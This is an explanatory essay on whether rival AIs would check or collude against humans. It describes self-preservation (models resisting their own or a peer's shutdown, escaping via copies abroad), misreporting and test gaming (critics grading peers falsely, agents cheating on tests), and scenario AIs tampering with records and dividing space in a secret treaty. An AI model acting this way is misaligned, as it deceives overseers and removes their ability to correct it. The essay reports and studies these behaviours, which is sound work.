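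Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its plans, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. DeepCent's own AI, Deep-1, studies the copy. Deep-1 is a version of an earlier model that China stole from OpenBrain, so the two AIs' failures are not independent. The two AIs become partners by spreading hundreds of thousands of copies of both throughout DeepCent's operations, so that neither can seize power without the other. Agent-4 helps Deep-1 improve into Deep-2.

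A whistleblower then reveals the evidence against Agent-4. The American president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is dangerous, but the results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records and draws attention to everything suspicious Elara-3 has done. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but by then it has copies abroad. It publishes its weights and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. The United States offers a share of its computing power to countries that accept inspections, but more than a dozen refuse and begin using Agent-4.

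Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of many weapons, but they estimate only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, and Elara-3 is improving faster than they are. In December 2027, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if America doesn't stop. When the Americans react with restraint, Agent-4 and Deep-2 contact Elara-3 directly and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the universe.

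The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 will get 25, and Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25 for the United States and its allies. Consensus-1 will enforce both this division and a public treaty on AI arms control. Making enough of the special chips takes almost a year, so governments first have to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining machines.

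| | Race ending, 2025 | Slowdown ending, 2025 | Scenario of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who negotiates | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, both misaligned | Safer-4, aligned, and DeepCent-2, misaligned | Elara-3, aligned, and Agent-4 and Deep-2, both misaligned |
| What they receive | A successor with a mixture of both AIs' goals | Safer-4 gets most of space and DeepCent-2 the rest | Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of space, the other two 25 each |
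| Who enforces it | Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 |
| Which humans know the terms | None | The White House | The highest levels of the US government |
| What happens to humans | Consensus-1 kills them | They live well under a world government that America controls | They keep Earth and a quarter of space, under an American-led government |

### What the aligned AI contributed

The aligned AI accounts for much of the difference. All three treaties replace the rivalry between AIs with a single enforcer, so a balance of power no longer protects anyone. Each party gets what its negotiator wrote into the enforcer's goals, and in the race ending no negotiator wanted anything for humans.

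But Elara-3 could demand terms because it was strong, and much of its strength came from human decisions. The American government forced OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to Elaris, which then ran more than 300,000 automated researchers. If Elara-3 had still been an honest AI at a company with few computers, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have had little reason to offer it anything. The government also had to decide which AI to trust. An accident earlier that year had helped prepare it for that decision. Another company's AI had removed a safety check from hospital software, and four patients had died. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 exists only because of a six-to-four vote.

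In a commentary on the 2026 scenario, the AI Futures Project compares the advantages of aligned and misaligned AIs. An aligned AI benefits from telling the truth, because a false story is hard to keep consistent, and it can expect human support once people know which AI is aligned. A misaligned AI has the advantage wherever attacking is easier than defending, because it doesn't mind causing harm, and it can act without asking anyone. For example, Agent-4 secretly assists criminals so that police forces will need its help against them. Elara-3 would not consider this, or would ask permission first.

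Caring about people also makes Elara-3 a weak bargainer. Suppose that Agent-4 and Deep-2 get nothing if they lose a war and value space in proportion to its size. With a 10 per cent chance of winning, they should accept any offer above 10 per cent of space, and the deal gives them 75 per cent. The Americans might have a 90 per cent chance of winning all of space in a war. Even if nobody died, they should prefer a guaranteed quarter only if they value it more than nine-tenths as much as the whole. Many people would probably feel that way, because a quarter of the universe is more than they can imagine using. The deaths a war would cause make the deal even more attractive. Agent-4 and Deep-2 know this, so they ask for more than their strength would justify.

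So an aligned AI can save people's lives and still lose most of what they might have had, and it loses more when its rivals can credibly threaten more people. The comparison gives no evidence about how often an aligned AI would be strong enough to negotiate at all. The 2026 scenario assumes that alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, and its main author acknowledged that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic than his colleagues.

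### Could unequal AIs agree?

Gatlen, a blogger who responded to *AI 2027*, accepts that Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would both gain from a deal but doubts that they could make one. If Agent-5 is much more capable, DeepCent-2 can't tell whether Agent-5 has hidden a trap in their joint successor. DeepCent-2 would want a larger share to make up for the risk, perhaps larger than Agent-5 would give. Used-car sales can fail for a similar reason. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer less for all of them, and the owners of good cars may refuse to sell.

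The successor also has to combine two sets of values, a step that one of Dai's critics had already doubted. Gatlen guesses there is a 90 per cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them accurately. In that time, humans might become suspicious or somebody might build a stronger AI. Agent-4 would have had the same difficulty when it designed Agent-5. Gatlen gives it only a 7 per cent chance of aligning its successor well enough in the one month that the story allows, and suspects that it would deliberately work slowly to avoid creating a replacement it couldn't trust. Gatlen says these percentages are guesses, but the point behind them is sound, because a misaligned AI that wants a successor also has to solve an alignment problem.

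Suppose that if the two AIs fight, Agent-5 wins 40 per cent of the time, DeepCent-2 wins 10 per cent of the time, and both are destroyed the other half of the time. They could instead agree to a lottery that deletes Agent-5 with a probability of 20 per cent and DeepCent-2 with a probability of 80 per cent. This would double each AI's chance of survival, but as with Dai's ten-sided die, nobody could make the loser accept the result.

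The AIs in the scenarios avoid part of this difficulty by checking hardware instead of minds. Inspectors can see whether a data centre is dark or a cable is cut. In the slowdown ending, both countries replace their chips at the same rate, starting with the most important, so neither gains much by stopping halfway. These measures don't prove that Consensus-1 will want what both designers think it will. In the 2026 scenario, even at the end of 2028, when Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, the AIs are only fairly certain that their agreement is among its goals. If the weaker AI demanded more certainty, the deal would fail.

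A reader of the scenario on the AI Futures Project blog objected that Agent-4 and Deep-2 also have to convince Elara-3 that they possess dangerous weapons, while wanting to hide that they are producing them. The same reader asked why other governments would sign a treaty in which America gives up its lead for no reason they can see. Those governments would probably suspect, correctly, that there was a secret agreement.

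If these objections are correct, AIs will find it harder to combine against humans than Yudkowsky expects, but that won't necessarily make humans safer. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are prepared to return to their takeover plan if the treaty collapses, and the author expects a world war in that case. Humans might then be the bystanders Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worried about.

### Who is really in charge

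Another reader of the 2026 scenario argued that its ending overstates how much control humans keep. The AIs run a system too complex for people to understand, so a human committee can approve their decisions but can't check them. The reader says the leaders have only a "Toy Steering Wheel". The reader also distinguishes an AI that does what people tell it from one that does what is good for them whatever they say. Consensus-1, built to keep the world stable, would be the second kind, and people would end up as its pets.

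The story supports some of this. Elara-3 persuades the White House not to ignore the threats, and settles the terms with the other AIs before reporting them. When the treaty causes economic disorder in 2028, the countries' AI advisers all recommend keeping to it, so no president could easily find a capable adviser who disagreed.

However, the White House hears the true terms and could refuse them, even though its AI has gone further in the talks than it expected. The Chinese leaders sign a treaty that conceals their fate, on the advice of an AI that has already betrayed them. They are like a client whose lawyer is secretly working for a share of the settlement. Both governments may not fully understand the negotiations, but the Chinese leaders can't refuse the real terms because they don't know them.

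The Americans also give up the power to change their minds, because no future election can reopen the treaty if Consensus-1 puts it above any later order, as in the slowdown ending. In the 2026 scenario, officials at the highest levels of one government permanently close three-quarters of space to humans without giving anyone else a vote.

The treaty therefore protects only some humans, because Elara-3 serves the United States and its allies. Other governments fall, and their countries join an American-led world government. Their people may live well, since the scenario includes a basic income for everyone, but they have little say in how they are governed. Even in America, according to the slowdown ending, a tiny group controls the AIs and has more power than any tycoon. An AI aligned with one group may still negotiate a treaty that leaves out most of humanity.

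### How much the stories can show

The scenarios show that a treaty between AIs that excludes humans is possible without far-fetched assumptions, and that an aligned AI could plausibly improve the terms. They can't show how probable either outcome is, because a detailed story depends on many steps. If it has eight, and each is 80 per cent likely given the previous ones, the whole story is only about 17 per cent likely, though every step may seem natural to the reader.

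The two stories that end with the same enforcer aren't independent evidence, because the 2026 scenario took the idea from *AI 2027*. The 2026 scenario's main author did so after trying an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it protected many nations, and finding problems with both. He doesn't know whether this reflects a real feature of such situations or his own lack of imagination. He also thinks the deal could just as plausibly have fallen through, and says he let it hold largely because that world was easier to describe.

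Kokotajlo, who advised on the scenario, found its rapid upheaval followed by a grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic. He took it seriously partly because similar things often happen in exercises his group runs, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. These exercises are some evidence that human players find such treaties natural, but weak evidence about how AIs would behave, because humans play the AIs.

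### AIs and governments that ask first

AIs would sign a treaty that leaves humans out only if they were willing to settle matters without them. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, suggests building AIs that are unwilling to do this. He argues that people should aim for superintelligence that is humble, cautious and multilateral.

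A humble AI takes seriously the chance that others are right, even when it is sure of its own view. Schwitzgebel compares it to a professor who could outargue any student about Kant, yet accepts that a student might be right on some point. A cautious AI avoids disrupting things even if it expects to improve them. It takes a small step, waits to see how others react and then reconsiders. Without this caution, a single agent that thinks a change would be good can impose it on everybody, even if 99 per cent of agents think it would be harmful. A multilateral AI seeks the approval of others before it acts, including humans and AIs with different designs or goals, and it doesn't manipulate them to get it.

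Schwitzgebel thinks a world with several superintelligences would reinforce these habits. To predict an equally capable AI, an AI might have to run through all of the other's reasoning, which it couldn't do while the other was responding to its moves. Even a superintelligence often couldn't foresee the results of acting alone, so it would have reason to be careful.

If Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 had been multilateral in this sense, they couldn't have made their deal, because it depended on deceiving both governments. A multilateral Elara-3 would have insisted on telling more than one government about the division of space. The AIs would include humans because they considered human approval necessary, even if humans had no power to bargain with. This protection would therefore still work after humans had become weak, when the others fail.

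Developers would have to instil these qualities reliably, which is the alignment problem again, although a disposition to ask first may be easier to specify than a complete set of human values. The qualities also put AIs at a disadvantage if only some have them. Agent-4 gained supporters by doing things that Elara-3 would have needed permission to do. An AI that never waits for agreement could defeat one that always does, unless enough other AIs were prepared to act together quickly against it.

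Schwitzgebel also mentions a version that draws on ancient Daoism, in which a superintelligence regards humans much as a nature lover regards wild animals and lets them be. Readers warned that people who love wild animals also manage their numbers and experiment on them for their own good, without asking. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree with the first reader to raise such a worry, who thought that real humility requires a genuine exchange with the other party.

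Governments could also reach an agreement while they can still write it themselves. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project recommended that the world's major powers make a deal to avoid racing to superintelligence. The United States and China would verify each other's slowdown, and superintelligence would arrive around 2040. Until then, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly. Kokotajlo wants companies to share everything except the weights, so that outsiders can check their work.

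The plan would keep a balance of power, but among governments and companies, which would watch one another while their AIs were still too weak to bargain for themselves. It would also spread power more widely than either treaty with an aligned AI does. It depends on two governments that distrust each other agreeing to inspections. In *AI 2027*, they discuss such a deal in December 2027 but do nothing, because neither wants to seem to give in or is convinced that inspections can guarantee the other's honesty. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

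## 2026: whether today's AI systems check or protect one another

In the AI Futures Project's exercises, people play the AIs. Other researchers have studied how real AI systems treat one another and humans. Most of these systems are language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Many now work as agents, which can also read files, run programs and send messages.

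None of today's AI systems is a power that others would have to balance. An agent in an experiment usually exists for a single task, owns nothing that anyone could take, and has few stable goals beyond its instructions. Its developer can retrain or replace it next month. The experiments therefore can't test whether rival AIs would deter one another, but they can test how current models tend to behave, such as whether a model that checks another model's work reports the other's failures. These tendencies matter because an enforcing majority needs members that act against wrongdoers. Yudkowsky's prediction that AIs will cooperate with each other and leave humans out would also look more plausible if models already favoured other AIs.

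### Models that protect other models

Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two University of California campuses presented *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They gave a "critic" model a routine job, such as grading another model's work or sorting files on a server. The critic could learn from documents in its working environment that the company would shut the other model down if the critic did the job faithfully. Nobody told the critic to prevent this. The researchers counted how often it departed from its instructions in a way that protected the other model.

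The experiments covered eight models from six developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the Chinese models GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. They used six scenarios and varied the peer's history with the critic. A good peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and an uncooperative one 2.1. In some trials the critic found this history in a company file. In others, the critic's instructions also mentioned the history, and in the rest the critic retrieved it from a summary of its own past work.

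Every model protected a peer in some trials, even a peer it recognised as uncooperative. Protection was more common when the peer had been cooperative, with rates of up to 99 per cent. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn 2026), a report for *Fortune*, gave some rates from an earlier version of the study with seven models. Gemini 3 Flash protected a trusted peer in 99.7 per cent of trials in one type of scenario, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in up to 97 per cent of trials in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused openly, telling the user that the shutdown was unethical and that its peer deserved an appeal.

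These are the highest rates, from the conditions most favourable to protection, so they don't represent typical model behaviour. But companies already use a similar setup, in which one AI reviews another's work. The researchers designed the grading tasks so that the peer deserved to fail, yet the critic often failed to act as a check on it.

Models were also more likely to protect themselves when they knew that a peer existed. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found the same in a separate experiment with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Each model faced decisions about its own shutdown, first with no mention of a peer and then after learning of one.

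| Model | Experiment | Protected itself, no peer | Protected itself, peer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Potter and colleagues | 1 per cent | 31 per cent |
| GPT-4o | Yang | 1 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yang | 2 per cent | 83 per cent |

In some of their written reasoning, the models treated their own survival as something the peer needed. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if the company shut it down, its peer would "lose its partner". In Yang's experiment, though, some of the four models overrode the decision, some refused on moral grounds, and some complied. Because this behavior varies so much between developers' models, training can probably change it.

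### Loyalty, habit or role play

According to Kahn, Potter and colleagues listed several possible explanations. The models might be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training text, or overgeneralizing a lesson from safety training about avoiding harm. They might also have a real motive to keep other models in existence. In *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, Rogelberg (2026) quoted the researchers as suggesting a general reluctance to harm other agents, or perhaps "something resembling AI solidarity".

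The setting gives some support to the idea that the models were role-playing. The researchers' fictional company was called OpenBrain, like the company in *AI 2027*, a story in which AIs secretly help each other against humans. A model that had learned from that story, or from discussions of it, might act out a similar one. Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) suggested that the models might have recognised that they were in a simulation. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai wasn't surprised by the results, because the models learn from human writing and "humans are protective by default". Potter replied to critics that the name "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive.

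Song partly answered the criticism that the set-up produced the behaviour. In March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that models in earlier experiments had schemed to save themselves largely because their prompts stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, the scheming almost disappeared. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. The team also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in software that companies ordinarily use for their agents, and the model often protected its peer there too. This makes it less likely that unusual software caused the behaviour, but the situation was still invented, and a model could have recognised it as a test.

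Solidarity is the explanation that would matter most under a balance of AIs, because it predicts that a model will do more for an AI than for a human in the same position. Researchers in the Second Look Fellowship tested this in *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong. They kept the working relationship the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low score. Across the four models tested, protection did not differ significantly between AIs and humans. To check that the models had understood whom they were grading, the researchers had a separate model read the critics' reports. It identified the subject as a person in at least 99.8 per cent of the human cases and as an AI in at least 95.7 per cent of the AI cases.

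This is evidence against a special loyalty to AIs, though it can't exclude a modest one. The replication had about 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and peer, so two rates near 50 per cent would have to differ by about 20 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. It also compared AI peers with human colleagues. In both versions, the person who lost out was the one giving the instructions, who received a false report or an unfinished job.

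The replication confirmed the direction of the original results but not their size. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the published rates, while Gemini 3 Flash, the source of the 99.7 per cent figure, differed by more than 20 points. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash in the same set-up, their results also differed from the published ones, perhaps because Google had changed the model in the meantime.

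The replication's results also make it hard to predict how later models will behave. In the Chinese model family Qwen3.5, small models generally protected their peers more than large ones did, although the trend was uneven. One would expect the opposite if protection came from understanding what AIs have in common, but larger models may also be better at noticing that they are being tested. With longer reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash protected its peer more often, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did so less often. In almost all the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. This rules out simple misunderstanding, but a model playing a role might write the same thing.

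### A taste for AI writing

A model could also favour AIs over humans without trying to protect them. Laurito and colleagues described such a tendency in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which *PNAS* published in 2025. They collected 109 products, 100 summaries of scientific papers and 250 film plots. For each item they had one description by a human and one by each of five language models, and they asked the same models to choose between a human's description and a model's.

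Laurito and colleagues found that AI models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while human judges did so 36 per cent of the time. If these rates held in a real shop, a seller who wrote his own description and competed with one who used GPT-4 for the same product would get most orders from people but few from AI shopping assistants. The researchers warned of a new kind of discrimination against humans in general.

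Each model might have been recognising its own style. To test this, Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 choices. He estimated how attractive each model's writing was to all the models and how far each model leaned towards AI writing in general, then checked whether models chose their own text more often than those two estimates would predict. The excess was about 2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The test would probably have detected an excess of 5 points, so any preference models have for their own writing here is far smaller than their shared taste for AI writing.

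Żatuchin applied the same test to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models chose between a passage they had written and one retrieved from elsewhere. The excess was about 15 points. But a passage written by a model also repeats claims the model would already make, so the choice may reflect agreement with those claims more than recognition of the writing. Models from the same family had a similar advantage with one another.

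A shared taste is worse for humans than a preference by each model for its own writing, because the biases of different companies' models would then partly cancel out. Here the biases all point the same way, though the models don't communicate and have no aim that concerns humans. Kulveit and colleagues described this sort of pressure, in which people lose influence although no AI breaks a rule. However, the models respond to the style of a description and not to who is selling. A human seller can therefore escape the disadvantage by having an AI write the description, but would then depend on that AI.

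### Us and them

Grace feared that all AIs would see the boundary between AIs and humans as the natural limit of the law's protection. Two experiments tested how models respond to such boundaries.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent then chose one of thirteen ways to split points between two others, with the fair split in the middle. When both groups consisted of agents, the agents tended to give more to a member of their own group than to a member of the other. When told that the other group was entirely human, they showed no such favouritism and chose splits near the middle.

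In this experiment the agents treated humans better than they treated AIs from another group. Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a special rule of fairness towards humans, which restrains a bias they picked up from human writing. The rule works only while an agent believes it is dealing with a human. That complicates Grace's advice to blur the line between humans and machines, because AIs can give humans special consideration only if they can tell who is human.

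In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted a classic conformity experiment. They gave twelve models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants, and measured how often a model switched to that answer.

| Who gave the wrong answer | How often models adopted it |
|---|---|
| Participants without a label | 13.3 per cent |
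| AIs, in a study that also included humans | 17.4 per cent |
| Humans, in a study that also included AIs | 11.8 per cent |
| Models of the same family | 16.4 per cent |
| Models of another family | 6.9 per cent |

Models followed a mistaken group somewhat more often when it was labelled as AIs than when it had no label, but labelling it as human made little difference. They were most resistant to models from another family. This slightly supports the hope that AIs will be divided among themselves, since the division between two companies' models had a larger effect than the division between models and humans. Even a meaningless division into blue and green groups had a strong effect, and models adopted the other colour's mistake only 4.2 per cent of the time.

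A participant who gave the right answer did not always help. When that participant came from the other group, the model became more likely to go along with its own group's mistake. Averaged over all the divisions, the rate rose to 21.4 per cent. The increase was smallest when the dissenter was human and the mistaken group consisted of AIs.

All these effects are much smaller than those in people. In the human study that Soffer and colleagues followed, 58 per cent of participants conformed to their own group's obvious mistake and 8 per cent to another group's. The models' effects also mostly disappeared when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before answering, as an agent making a serious decision usually would.

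### Sellers that stop competing

Pricing experiments come closest to a contest between rivals, because each seller gains by taking the other's customers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues had language models set prices for competing firms. The models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

An invented example shows why sellers might do this without any agreement. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs them 10 to make, to 100 buyers a day. If they compete hard, the price falls to 11 and each earns 50 a day. If both charge 15, each earns 250. A seller that cuts its price to 14 wins all the buyers and earns 400 that day, but its rival then responds and both charge 11 from then on. Over ten days, a seller earns 2,500 if both keep charging 15, but only 850 if it cuts its price on the first day. A program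 that tries different prices can learn this from its earnings alone. Buyers pay an extra 400 a day when the price is 15 instead of 11.

Adding sellers helps buyers less than one might hope. With ten sellers sharing the market equally, each earns 500 over ten days by keeping the price at 15, and 490 by undercutting the others and starting a price war. With eleven, undercutting earns more. But if the sellers expect to compete every day for a hundred days, even a hundred of them would each earn slightly more by keeping the price high. Having many AIs therefore does not guarantee competition if they are patient and can see one another's prices.

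*Institutional AI* (2026) reviews related findings. By 2020, economists had shown that much simpler learning programs could settle on high prices without communicating. In a 2024 experiment, firms run by language models with lasting memory divided a market, each specialising in certain goods, without communicating directly. Affonso (2026) described online platforms and sellers that separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. Their strategies complemented each other and harmed consumers, even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

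This is the clearest laboratory example of an arrangement that protects its members at an outsider's expense. The sellers deter each other from cutting prices and neither gains on the other, much as in a balance of power. They don't need to read each other's code, as Yudkowsky's superintelligences would, and their goals remain opposed. Competition law in most countries forbids agreements to fix prices, but sellers that separately learn to charge high prices may never have made such an agreement.

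However, the buyers lose because they are buyers, and they would lose just as much if they were AIs. The profits would go to the sellers' owners, who are human under present law. Firms run by humans sometimes behave the same way. The experiments are therefore evidence that opposed goals are a weak protection for anyone left out of the bargain, but not that AIs combine against humans as such.

### Models that report one another

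The enforcing majority also depends on members exposing a plot when they hear of one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examines a July 2026 hack of the company Hugging Face, which about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, according to a passage that a reader quoted under the report.

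*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) describes a controlled experiment with 420 teams of three agents. The agents on each team all used the same model, one of seven in the study. Every agent got a programming task with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating. Each team also had a fourth member, scripted by the researchers. It either said that it had cheated and that everyone did, said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, or posted nothing.

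When the fourth member stayed silent, 62.9 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 66.2 per cent after it confessed to cheating and 55.7 per cent after it set an honest example. Some models nearly always cheated and others hardly ever did, and the teammate's message affected only those in between. Agents that cheated after hearing the confession were also four times as likely to claim that cheating was normal, at 13.7 per cent against 3.4. Agents told that a human auditor would read their team's chat discussed their tasks, which their instructions forbade, about twice as often as those not told.

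Models differed most in whether their final reports mentioned the teammate's cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in 90 to 97 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in about 87 per cent, while the other five models did so in 20 per cent or fewer. Both models that reliably reported the cheating come from Anthropic, as does Claude Haiku 4.5, which openly refused to help shut down its peer. The models and situations differed, but in both cases the user would have learned what was going on.

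The difference between models could matter a great deal to a conspiracy. In the earlier example of twenty equal AIs that considered robbing humans, the plotter needed eleven partners. If one AI in five would report the plot and nobody knew which, the chance of exposure after eleven approaches would be about 91 per cent. But a plotter that knew which models tended to keep quiet would approach only those. If eight of the twenty were reliable informers, it could still find eleven partners without approaching any of them. If nine were, it would have to approach at least one.

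If all the informers came from one company, humans would be relying on that company's share of the world's powerful AIs. They would also be relying on those AIs to keep informing under much harder conditions than in this test. Ozer and colleagues' agents had nothing to lose by mentioning a teammate that had already confessed, and the teammate had offered them nothing to keep quiet, whereas an AI plotting against humans would offer each of the others part of what humans own.
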